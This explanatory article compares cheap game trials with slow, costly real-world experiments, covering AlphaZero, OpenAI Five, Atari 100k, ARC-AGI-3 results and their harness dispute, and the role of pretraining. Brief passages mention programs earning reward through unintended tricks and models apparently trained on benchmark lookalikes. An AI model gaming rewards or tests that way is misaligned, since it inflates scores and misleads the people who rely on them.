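# Unlimited cheap trials in games versus slow, costly experiments in the real world

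## What a trial costs and why it matters for learning

Trial-and-error learning means improving a skill or a design by making attempts and observing the results. Computer programs have reached superhuman play at chess and Go this way, and chemists, drug companies and governments do something similar when they run experiments. Attempts differ enormously in how much time and money they take and how much harm a failure can do. AlphaZero, a board-game program from the company DeepMind, played tens of millions of games against itself within hours, and its losses harmed nobody. A drug company may wait years to learn whether one medicine works. The automation of science, and how quickly AI systems can become capable outside the computer, depend partly on how well methods that rely on many fast, cheap attempts work when attempts are slow and expensive.

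A trial here means one attempt whose outcome a learner can observe and use, such as a game, a robot's grasp, a chemical reaction, a patient's treatment, or a public policy.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called the reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher reward.

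In one game, two players take turns removing one or two matches from a pile, and whoever removes the last match wins. A program could learn this game through self-play, which means playing against a copy of itself. It could start with a table that gives an even chance of taking one or two matches from a pile of any size. After each game, it slightly raises the chances of the winner's moves and lowers those of the loser's. With four matches left, the right move is to take one, because an opponent who faces three matches loses against correct play. The program isn't told this, but taking one from four wins more often than taking two, so over many games the chance of that move rises until the program almost always makes it.

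The table is a simple case of a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Because the reward arrives only at the end of the game, a loss lowers the chance of every move the loser made, including the good ones, and only repeated play separates the good moves from the bad. The problem gets worse as attempts get longer. When a language model learns this way, a basic method has to work out which of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments the model writes) mattered in a single attempt, according to the introduction to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, a 2026 interview about rebuilding DeepMind's earlier program AlphaGo.

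The program also learns only from the games that its own policy leads to. If it stopped taking one match from four, it could never learn that the move wins. So it has to keep trying moves that look inferior, which is harmless in a game with matches but can seriously harm patients in a medical experiment.

### How trials differ

The obvious difference between trials is price. *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999), a study of how engineers should organise their tests, puts the cost of a physical car prototype for a crash test at hundreds of thousands of dollars. Making and testing one chemical compound with automated methods could cost a few dollars.

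Feedback delay is the time between making an attempt and knowing its result. It can be long even when the attempt is easy. Sending a customer an offer takes a moment, but learning whether the customer stays for a year takes a year. People who cannot wait often use a proxy measure, something quick or cheap to observe in place of the outcome they care about.

Noise makes a result less informative. Loch and colleagues describe a test by its fidelity *f*, where the chance of a correct reading is (1 + *f*)/2. At *f* = 0 the test is no better than a coin toss, and at *f* = 1 it is always right. At *f* = 0.8 it is right nine times in ten, but if a design had a 10% chance of being the best one beforehand, a favourable reading raises that chance only to 50%. This is because there are so many more wrong designs that they produce as many false positives as the right one produces true positives.

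Some trials cannot be repeated under the same conditions. A chessboard can be reset exactly, but *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) gives the example of a pump that wears, so next month's test runs on a slightly different pump. Other trials cannot be undone. Almost any physical system can damage itself or its surroundings, and if nobody can restore the earlier state, the failure permanently reduces learning or choice. Trials also differ in whether many can run at once. A laboratory can test a thousand mixtures together in small wells, but a country has one central bank and can try only one monetary policy at a time.

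A simulator, a program that computes what would happen after an action, can replace a slow, costly trial with a quick one. A chess simulator is exact because the rules fully determine the result of each move. Simulators of other systems have a simulation gap, a difference between how the program behaves and how the real system does. In *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (Quanta Magazine, 2018), Chelsea Finn, then a doctoral student working on robot arms, said that simulations supplied an arm with basic physics but missed the details of touching surfaces. The arm still had to practice on real bottles to learn to screw on a cap.

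### Trials and rounds

The number of trials says little about how long a project takes, because trials can run side by side. The number of rounds matters more. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (2022) has a clean definition: in each round the learner commits to a set of trials, runs them in parallel, and sees the results only after all of them have finished. Then it chooses the next set. If rounds follow one another without overlap and take about equally long,

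project time = rounds × (design time + running time + analysis time).

Suppose an engineer wants to know, to within one degree, the temperature at which a new coating cracks, and knows only that it is between 0 and 1,000 degrees. In each trial, the engineer heats one coated sample to a chosen temperature and checks whether it cracks. A round of trials takes one day to plan, seven days to heat and two days to inspect, regardless of the number of samples. Each sample costs $500.

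| Plan | Trials | Rounds | Time | Cost of samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every degree at once | 999 | 1 | 10 days | $499,500 |
| Nine temperatures per round | 27 | 3 | 30 days | $13,500 |
| The midpoint of the remaining range | 10 | 10 | 100 days | $5,000 |

With nine samples per round, the engineer first tests every hundred degrees from 100 to 900, which narrows the answer to a range of 100 degrees. The second round narrows it to 10 degrees, and the third to a single degree. With one sample per round, the engineer tests the midpoint of the remaining range, which halves it each time, so ten rounds divide it by 1,024. All three plans answer the question equally well, but testing one sample at a time takes ten trials instead of 999 and ten times as long as running all 999 in parallel.

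A thousand trials run in sequence would take 10,000 days, or 27 years. Ten would settle the original question, and the engineer could use the other 990 to study 99 more questions of the same size. Each question could build on the last answer, such as whether a thicker coat lasts longer, and then whether a different binder helps the thicker coat. At the end the engineer would probably have a much better coating, while the parallel plan would give a precise number for the first one.

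The parallel plan does map the whole range, which the sequence does not. Suppose the coating cracks between 300 and 340 degrees and then holds again up to 800. The map shows this, but the halving search can miss the lower band because it assumes a single threshold. One false reading also sends all later trials of the halving search into the wrong half, whereas on the map it stands out among its neighbours.

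The identity also limits how much time automation can save. Software that eliminated the time spent on planning and inspection would shorten each round from ten days to seven. To save more, the engineer would have to heat the samples for less time or use fewer rounds.

Loch and colleagues worked out the best compromise for a simple case. There are *N* candidate designs, one of which is right, and a test reveals for certain whether a candidate is the right one. Each test costs *c*, and waiting for one round of results costs *c*<sub>τ</sub>. Except at the extremes, the cheapest number of rounds is

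½ + √(¼ + 2*cN*/*c*<sub>τ</sub>), rounded down.

For 100 equally likely candidates and a test that costs half as much as one wait, the best plan has ten rounds, with 19 candidates in the first, 17 in the next, and so on down to one. The engineer should test all hundred together if a wait costs at least as much as testing them all, and one at a time if a test costs more than about fifty waits. Noisy tests favour larger rounds, because a doubtful result is less worth waiting for.

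According to the same account, both kinds of shift have happened in industry. When new chemistry made compounds cheap, drug firms went from testing five or ten per round to testing hundreds or thousands. For car makers, the main gain was shorter delays, since computer models returned results almost at once, and this favours many quick rounds over a few big ones. But the model probably understates the value of rounds, because it assumes that a failed test rules out one candidate and gives no information about the rest, whereas each result in the coating example rules out half the range. The more a result reveals about trials not yet run, the more the learner loses by committing to them in advance.

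### Sample efficiency, computing and rounds

Sample efficiency is how few trials a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues measure it by setting a required performance and finding the smallest amount of data from which the training method produces a policy that exceeds it. Compute efficiency is how little calculation the learner needs to reach the same level. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes a program that was sample-efficient but not compute-efficient. It learned to design neural networks after 12,800 examples, very few by the standards of the time, but each example required training a whole network to completion.

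A trial in a game takes little besides computing, so a learner that wastes trials just needs more machines. A laboratory trial also requires a physical experiment, and a researcher may gladly use a week of computer time to avoid running ten reactions.

A learner can use few trials and still need far too many rounds of collecting them. Matsushima, Furuta and colleagues (2020) made this point with simulated walking and running robots in *Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Based Offline Optimization*. If a program collects *B* steps of experience with each version of its policy and uses *I* versions, it collects *I* × *B* steps in total, which is the number used to measure sample efficiency. They proposed counting *I* as well, because in medicine or robotics somebody has to check every new policy before using it.

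SAC, an existing algorithm, was the best method in the comparison by the usual measure, the amount of experience needed to reach good performance. It needed less than BREMEN, the paper's own method. But SAC changed its policy after every step, so it went through 100,000 to 500,000 versions. BREMEN needed five to ten, with 100,000 or 200,000 steps collected for each. If every new version required one day of safety checks, the checks would take at most ten days for BREMEN and at least 270 years for SAC.

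BREMEN uses more computation to reduce the number of rounds of data collection. After each round, it fits several models of how the robot moves to all the data so far and trains a new policy inside those models. It keeps the new policy close to the one that gathered the latest data, since the models are unreliable for movements the robot hasn't tried. Then it runs the new policy on the robot to collect the next batch. SAC often made hardly any progress when limited to the same small number of rounds. All of these experiments took place in a physics simulator, so they show that a few rounds can be enough for such tasks, but not how well the method would perform with a real machine's wear and noise.

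A learner may need only a handful of rounds in the simplest theoretical setting, the bandit problem, where it chooses repeatedly among the same options and each choice leaves the situation unchanged. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (2019) cites a proof that the number of rounds needed for the best worst-case performance over *T* choices grows only as log log *T*, which increases only slightly as *T* goes from a thousand to a billion. For learners that compare options in pairs, the guarantees in *Batched Dueling Bandits* include a penalty factor of *T*<sup>1/*B*</sup> for working in *B* rounds. With a million comparisons, that factor is 1,000 for two rounds, 100 for three and 10 for six, so the first few extra rounds bring most of the benefit.

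Learning is harder when actions lead to new situations, as they do in chess or in running a factory. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, when each round can collect only a limited amount of data, no fixed number of rounds is enough for all such problems without further assumptions, even if the learner may use any policy in each round. Intuitively, a learner cannot study the endgame until it plays well enough to reach one. Playing a thousand games in parallel doesn't remove this limit, because the learner plays all of them at the same beginner's level.

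### Two lists of what makes learning easy or hard

The contrast between games and the world was a common theme by February 2018, two months after DeepMind first posted its AlphaZero results. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine. In the same month Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, drew up a list of properties shared by the successes of reinforcement learning up to then. Three of the five concern the cost of trials:

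- experience is available in almost unlimited amounts;
- the program can play against itself, which supplies it with opponents for free;
- rewards come quickly and often, so the delay between action and consequence is short.

The remaining two are a simplified version of the task and a reward that the program cannot earn through an unintended trick. Irpan considered none of the five strictly necessary, but he thought most real settings lacked easy experience, and he could find only two practical uses of the technique in production, both at Google. His list has held up better than that count, which dates from early 2018.

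Dulac-Arnold and colleagues came at the matter from the other end a year later, with nine obstacles that reinforcement learning meets on real systems such as data centres, robots and recommendation services. Five of them are about the cost of trials:

- The learner must often start from fixed logs of an earlier controller, because the owners will not hand over the system to a program that performs badly at first.
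- It must learn from few samples on the real system. There is often just one copy of that system, and a single step can last anywhere from an hour to several months.
- It must respect safety limits while it is still learning, although the logs contain few violations to learn from.
- It must act at the system's own pace. Nobody can fast-forward a building's cooling to collect a year of experience overnight.
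- Rewards and other signals arrive late. A recommendation service may wait weeks to find out whether a suggestion was any good.

Three of the other obstacles are large ranges of possible actions, unclear or conflicting goals, and operators' demand for explanations. The remaining obstacle, hidden or changing conditions, is serious, but it can arise even in a game that costs nothing to play.

The 2019 list rests on practitioners' judgement and does not estimate how much each obstacle slows learning. *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, a 2020 follow-up by Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, defined the obstacles formally and examined their effects on leading algorithms. The researchers built the obstacles into simulated control tasks, where they could run enough trials.

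The cases are ordered roughly from the cheapest trials to the most expensive. The first are games, along with mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer. Robots, self-driving cars and automated laboratories come next, followed by drug trials, business decisions and public policy, where results can take years or decades. The last are fusion plasmas, rockets and AI itself, where some failures cannot be undone.

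## AlphaZero: 44 million games in nine hours

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) by playing against itself, starting from random moves. DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo had first trained on thousands of human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) presented a successor that learned Go without human games, and AlphaZero followed two months later, using a more general form of the same method. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), AlphaZero was the first program to show that a game player could be both general and strong.

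### From one game to a better player

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It takes a board position and computes a probability for every move and an expected result between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win), with 0 for a draw. The parameters start out random, so both outputs are meaningless at first.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe a training loop with four steps:

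1. The network computes move probabilities and an expected result for the current position.
2. The program runs 800 simulations on an internal copy of the board. Each one follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that the search hasn't examined yet. The program prefers moves with a high network probability, moves that have led to good positions so far, and moves it has rarely tried. The network evaluates the new position, and the program averages that value into its estimate of every move on the line.
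3. The program picks a move at random, in proportion to how many simulations tried it. Both sides continue like this until the game ends, and the rules determine the result.
4. The program adjusts the parameters so that the network's probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its expected result comes closer to the actual one. Later games use the adjusted network.

The search usually finds better moves than the network alone because it looks ahead using the exact rules. In the game with matches, a search from four can try taking one, check both of the opponent's replies, and find that the program gets the last match either way. It can do this in the first game, while a program without search needs many games to learn the move. In chess the search rarely reaches the end of the game, so it depends more on the network's estimates of the positions where it stops.

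Training reduces a loss function, a measure of the network's error:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π**<sup>T</sup> log **p** + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result *z* and the network's estimate *v*. If the estimate was 0.2 and the player lost, so that *z* = −1, the term is (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44.

The second term compares the network's move probabilities **p** with **π**, the share of simulations that tried each move. It is the sum of each share times the logarithm of the network's probability for that move, with the sign reversed. If a position has three legal moves with network probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the search tried them 200, 520 and 80 times, the shares are 25%, 65% and 10%, and the term is 1.12. The term is lowest, at 0.86, when the probabilities equal the shares, so training makes the second move more likely and the other two less likely.

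In the third term, *θ* stands for the parameters and ‖*θ*‖² for the sum of their squares. The constant *c* sets the strength of the penalty on large parameters, which keeps the network from fitting the quirks of particular games too closely.

### A training target from every move

The search also helps separate good moves from bad ones, which a single result cannot do, by supplying a training target at every position. A chess game of 80 moves gives 80 sets of search probabilities as well as one result. A good move by the loser can still become more likely, because its target depends on the search at that position, not on who won.

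In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much search added to AlphaGo Zero's play. The full program had a rating of 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means about a 75% chance of winning. Without search, when it played the network's most probable move, its rating was 3,055, slightly below that of the 2015 AlphaGo. Search therefore gives the network a much stronger player to imitate, and a better network makes the next search stronger.

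The program also tried out many more moves than it played. At 800 simulations per move, an 80-move game takes 64,000 simulations, and 44 million such games take 2.8 trillion. Each simulation requires knowing exactly which position follows a move. A chemist without an exact simulator would have to run real reactions to get the same help in choosing which reaction to run next.

### Games per second

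Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with 700,000 updates on batches of 4,096 positions. They used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the networks. A year later, Silver, Hubert and colleagues published the full evaluation, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, in *Science*, with a much longer training run for Go. Yamashita's *AlphaZero paper difference between 2017 and 2018* (2019) compares the figures in the two versions.

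| Run | Games | Time | Search time per move | Games per second | Updates per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | 40 ms | 1,360 | 22 |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | 80 ms | 560 | 16 |
| Go (2017 version) | 21 million | 34 hours | 200 ms | 170 | 6 |
| Go (2018 version) | 140 million | 13 days | 200 ms | 125 | 0.6 |

A person who played one game of chess an hour without sleeping would need about 5,000 years to play 44 million games. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, after four hours of training, or roughly 20 million games if it played at a steady rate. In the 2018 evaluation, it won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost six and drew the rest.

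The chess figures are consistent. At 40 milliseconds per move, an 80-move game takes 3.2 seconds, so 5,000 chips playing one game each would finish about 1,560 games a second. The Go figures are less certain. Yamashita asked on a computer Go mailing list whether the change was a typo, since the number of updates had stayed the same. DeepMind's summary, *AlphaZero* by Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018), also gives 13 days.

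AlphaGo Zero's runs give a better idea of how many rounds such learning takes. It played 4.9 million games in three days, then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A longer run had 29 million games in 40 days. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), which describes an independent rebuild of the method, explains that AlphaGo Zero tested a new network after every 1,000 updates. The new network took over only if it won at least 55% of 400 games against the current one. The three-day run had 700,000 updates, so it had room for 700 tests, about one every six minutes. If each round had taken a week, as a round of laboratory experiments might, 700 rounds would have taken more than 13 years, even with unlimited games in parallel. AlphaZero dropped the test and always generated games with the latest network.

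### Why each game cost so little

DeepMind gave AlphaZero the exact rules as code, and the program used them to work out the positions in its search, recognise the end of a game and score it. The simulation therefore matched the real game exactly, and because the result was unambiguous, the program never had to repeat a game to check a noisy measurement.

Losses were harmless, so the program could begin with random play. No game affected another, so thousands could run at once. The programmers could also stop a chess game that ran too long and count it as a draw, whereas a doctor cannot end a patient's treatment that way because recovery is slow.

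The run still needed 5,000 chips for nine hours, or 45,000 chip-hours. If each chip-hour cost one dollar, the games would cost $45,000 in total, or about a tenth of a cent each. Tian and colleagues needed 2,000 graphics processors for nine days to reach superhuman strength at Go, and considered computing on AlphaZero's scale out of reach for most researchers.

### 45,000 years of Dota 2

OpenAI's program OpenAI Five played even more. It learned Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five fight over a map that each side can only partly see. A game lasts about 45 minutes and involves about 20,000 actions per player. In April 2019 the program beat the world champions 2–0.

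OpenAI (2019) reported that its Dota 2 program played the equivalent of about 45,000 years in ten months, at a rate of 250 years a day. The figures agree because the program trained on only 180 days of that period, according to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019). A professional who played ten hours a day for ten years would collect about four years of experience, less than a ten-thousandth as much. For an earlier stage, OpenAI (2018) reported 180 years a day, or 900 if each of the five players counts separately, as *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (The Register, 2018) pointed out.

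Dota's code takes milliseconds to compute each step, compared with nanoseconds for chess or Go, and OpenAI ran the games at about half their normal speed because that let it run more than twice as many at once. At that speed, playing 250 years of Dota a day requires about 180,000 simultaneous games.

Running more games in parallel had diminishing returns. In small experiments on early training, Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much experience per update reduced the number of updates needed by a factor of only about 2.5, so the program learned sooner but used about three times as much experience in total.

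The program also needed fresh data. Learning slowed significantly when the data came from a version of the program only a few minutes old. An early design waited for whole games to finish, by which time the data was several hours old and often useless or harmful. Using each piece of data two or three times halved the learning speed, and using it eight times could prevent the program from becoming competent at all. This method would work poorly in a laboratory, where results take days to arrive and cost too much to use only once.

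OpenAI Five had no search to supply a target for each move. Instead, its designers rewarded it during the game for actions such as collecting resources and killing opponents. When OpenAI rewarded only wins and losses in a simpler one-against-one version, the program learned about ten times more slowly and ended up weaker. The extra rewards worked well, but people who knew the game had to choose them.

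Some of the 45,000 years did not contribute to the final skill, because the researchers kept changing the program and the game's publisher kept changing the rules. When Berner and colleagues trained a new copy from scratch with the final design, it took two months and a fifth of the computing, and it beat the original in over 98% of games. They could not have started with that design because they arrived at it by trying earlier ones.

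### What free trials leave untested

With each trial taking almost no time or effort, both programs surpassed the best humans without copying human games. Independent runs of AlphaZero reached similar strength. Forty-four million games of 80 moves contain about 3.5 billion positions, while *Learning to Play* puts the number of possible chess positions at 10<sup>47</sup>, so the network had to generalise from a tiny fraction of the possible positions.

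Neither project tried to find out how few games would have been enough, because nobody had a reason to use fewer. AlphaZero's chess training used 2.9 billion positions, fewer than its games produced. In the longer Go run, training used about one position in seven, assuming 150 moves a game. Other programs have since learned to play games with far less practice.

Some simple lessons took the programs many games to learn. A ladder in Go is a long chain of forced moves that can run across the whole board, and beginners learn about it early. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only late in its training, and the program that Tian and colleagues built had not fully mastered them after 20 million games. A prototype of that program still won all 20 games against top professionals, so the weakness mattered little in Go. Where each attempt costs thousands of dollars, a learner is of little use if it needs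 millions of examples to learn something a person can explain in a minute.

Human knowledge may also be more useful when trials are expensive. Silver and colleagues trained a second network to predict experts' moves in a collection of human games. It was better at first, but the self-taught player overtook it within 24 hours. The head start hardly matters for a program that can play more than a million games a day, but a chemist who can run ten experiments a week might never reach the point where starting from scratch gives better results.

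Both programs also had narrow tasks. AlphaZero needed separate training for each game. OpenAI Five could play 17 of Dota's 117 characters, and when OpenAI tried to extend this to 25, the program learned too slowly for the championship match. When OpenAI opened the program to the public for four days, it won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games, but 29 teams found ways to beat it. Silver and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that AI systems often failed when a task changed even slightly.

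Silver and Hassabis hoped that similar techniques would help with protein folding, reducing energy use and the search for new materials. Researchers have since applied the same method to mathematical proofs, which a program can check as exactly as a chess result. But a program can't check a new material that exactly, so somebody has to make it and measure it.

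## Learning from few attempts: Atari, ARC-AGI-3 and reasoning from little data

A learner that needs only a few attempts is very useful when somebody has to make and measure each one. People need very few attempts to learn a new video game. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake et al., 2016) compares a professional gamer with DQN, a DeepMind program that learned 49 Atari games from the screen and the score. The gamer practised each game for about two hours. DQN played each game for about 924 hours, or 38 days, and trained on every frame about eight times. It reached human level or better on 29 of the 49 games.

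DQN had particular trouble with Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes and must get inside before time runs out. After 924 hours, it scored less than 10% of the gamer's result. A later version reached 83%, but it was below 3.5% after its first two hours, compared with about 1.5% for random play. Two of the researchers matched the gamer after watching two minutes of expert play on YouTube and practicing for at most 20 minutes.

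That was an informal test on a game that DQN was known to be bad at, and the comparison isn't quite fair, because people already know a lot before they start playing. They expect that objects will persist and that falling into icy water is bad. Lake and colleagues suspect that players use such knowledge to form a quick theory of the game and then plan with it. DQN had to start from scratch on each game, and even had to learn how to interpret the screen images.

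In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill by itself is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can increase a system's skill through unlimited practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. By that measure, two equally strong chess programs would get very different scores if one had needed AlphaZero's 44 million games and the other a thousand.

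### Atari in two hours

The Atari 100k test gives a program 100,000 steps in each of 26 games, which is about two hours of play. It measures the result against a person who has also had two hours to practise:

(program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Scores are scaled so that random play gets 0% and the human player gets 100%. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced EfficientZero, the first program to pass the human level on average from so little play, with a mean score of 194.3% and a median of 109.0%. DQN had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% on the same games with 500 times as much play.

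EfficientZero is a modified version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that doesn't need to be given the rules. MuZero turns the screen into a list of numbers, and a neural network learns to predict how an action changes those numbers and what reward follows. MuZero then searches ahead using this learned model, much as AlphaZero did using the exact rules. After only two hours of play the model is poor, and MuZero scored a mean of 56% and a median of 23%. Ye and colleagues made three changes.

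The most important change gave the model more to learn from. MuZero trained its model only on rewards, expected results and choices of action, which give very little information per step. EfficientZero also compares the numbers it predicted for the next screen with those it computes from the actual next screen, so each step supplies hundreds of corrections, even when the reward is zero. Without this change, the mean dropped to 88% and the median to 34%.

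EfficientZero also predicts the total reward over several steps instead of the reward at each one. In Pong, a paddle that doesn't move will clearly miss the ball, but the exact frame on which the point will be scored is hard to predict. Without this change the median was 55%.

The last change made old data more useful. An earlier game came from a weaker player, so its result is a bad guide to what the current player could achieve from the same position. EfficientZero keeps only the first few rewards from an old game, and fewer the older the game is, then runs a new search to estimate the rest. This takes extra computing but reduces the need to play more games. Without this change, the median was 84%. OpenAI Five learned more slowly when it reused its data, but it had enough new data to discard the old.

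The averages hide large differences between games:

| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero | Share of human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 414.1 | 1,432% |
| Q*bert | 163.9 | 13,455 | 13,781.9 | 102% |
| Frostbite | 65.2 | 4,334.7 | 296.3 | 5% |
| Private Eye | 24.9 | 69,571.3 | 96.7 | 0.1% |

EfficientZero beat the human score in 14 of the 26 games. Without Breakout, its mean score would be 145%. On Frostbite it did much worse than an earlier method, SPR, which scored 1,821.5. So "human-level" describes its average, and someone with a particular task in mind couldn't have counted on human-level performance.

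EfficientZero also had to divide each continuous movement into five settings, which is a serious limitation for robots. *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the approach to continuous control. 100,000 steps is a small number for a video game, but a chemist running ten experiments a week would need 192 years to do that many.

### Counting actions in unfamiliar games

Chollet co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of how well AI systems learn new things. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of small games that nobody has seen before. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has up to five keys, an undo key and a pointer. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the keys do and what counts as winning. The games contain no words or familiar symbols and rely on simple ideas such as gravity or being inside something.

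The score depends on the number of actions. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the program takes *a*, it gets

level score = min(1.15, *h*/*a*)²

A program that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps a lucky shortcut on one level from dominating the average. The foundation describes the maximum as 115%, but the formula as printed squares the limit, which gives 132%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1/15 for the first to 5/15 for the last. A program that takes twice the baseline number of actions on each of the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15 × 25%, or 10%. No game score can exceed the weighted share of levels completed.

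Under this rule, a program can compute for an hour before it presses a key without lowering its score, so the score measures something close to sample efficiency, not compute efficiency.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept the game only if at least two of them finished it. Its statement that humans can solve all the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can. The baseline for each level is also a little better than a typical player's result, because it is the median result among only those who completed the level.

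In March 2026 the best AI systems could do almost nothing in these games. By September one of them had practically a perfect score:

| 2026 | System | Setup | Score on hidden games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

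The March figure comes from the paper's April revision, and the Claude Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's July post about that model. Progress wasn't steady, since ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% and 0.18% for those two models, no better than in March.

The two results for GPT-6 Astra differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the game and controls what it remembers. OpenAI had raised this issue in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise older material when it ran out of room. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these changes tripled its scores. ARC Prize replied that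 it tests everyone the same way to keep the comparison fair.

By September ARC Prize was publishing both kinds of result. According to its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to none. That was 34 points above its score in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

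The difference makes sense if the aim is to learn from few actions, because a player who forgets what an action revealed about the game may have to repeat it. The 62.7% is the better number for comparing models, but the 99.9% is probably a better guide to how many attempts a system would need in use, since nobody would make a system forget its reasoning if they had to pay for each experiment.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96% of levels. It wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules in its own shorthand. The winner of a 2025 preview contest instead learned which actions changed the screen, tried many of them, and scored 12.58%. Retrodict, a program on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, first tests each proposed rule against everything it has recorded so far, so it can often reject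 a wrong rule without taking another action.

Astra's run in the adapter cost $19,000, or about $340 a game if it played each of the 55 hidden games once, compared with roughly $20 a game for the human testers. The higher price would still be worth paying if every action were a $10,000 experiment.

The games are much easier to learn from than laboratory experiments, though. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, players can restart a level, and the designers made sure a person could work out each game in about 20 minutes. The results are strong evidence that AI systems can now learn simple, reliable rules from very few attempts. They don't measure how many attempts a system needs when outcomes are noisy or the rules aren't simple.

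### What pretraining has already paid for

Unlike AlphaZero, which started from nothing, large language models such as Astra first go through pretraining, in which they learn to predict enormous amounts of text and other data. Much of their advantage comes from this training.

Suppose a game could follow any of 1,024 rules. If all are equally likely, a player needs ten yes-or-no results to find the right one, as in the halving search for the coating's cracking temperature. If pretraining has taught the player that games usually work a certain way, the player may give the right rule a probability of one in four from the start, and then two results can be enough. In general, a rule with probability *p* requires about −log<sub>2</sub> *p* perfectly informative results.

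The player needed eight fewer results on this game only because it had already seen so much data. Some of that data came from other people's experiments. A model that has read a million chemistry papers can skip many reactions because chemists already ran them. Pretraining reduces the new data needed for later tasks, and all of those tasks share the same pretraining, but the whole process still uses a lot of data. Pretraining can also mislead the model. If the right rule seems so strange that the model gives it a one-in-a-million probability, finding it takes about 20 results, twice as many as with no expectations.

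Developers can also give a model extensive practice on a particular test. For the foundation's two earlier puzzle tests, a model could generate new puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened, whether or not anyone intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model used the tests' colour code, in which 3 means green and 6 means magenta, although the prompt did not include this code.

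To make practising on lookalikes harder, the foundation keeps 110 of the 135 ARC-AGI-3 games hidden and gives them different mechanics from the public ones. But a score on the hidden games doesn't show how many generated lookalikes a model has practised on, so Chollet's objection to skill gained through practice applies here too, though less strongly than to chess.

Some learning from few examples is possible without pretraining. CompressARC is a small network that trains only on the puzzle it is solving and searches for the shortest description that fits the puzzle. ARC Prize lists it at 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 and about 4% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The winner of the 2025 contest on ARC-AGI-2 trained on generated puzzles and scored 24%.

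### A falling apple

Some people think that a good enough reasoner would hardly need experiments. The best-known version of this claim is *That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In the story, Earth receives a picture of about four million bits through the flickering of stars, and then another every ten years. People on this Earth are much cleverer than we are, and after a few pictures they understand the physics of the world the pictures come from. Yudkowsky concludes that an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it might still consider Newton's theory more likely.

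Yudkowsky accepts that a single bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, the same halving as in the example with 1,024 rules. But a webcam image contains millions of bits, and the basic laws of physics fit on a page, so by this count the reasoner has far more data than it needs.

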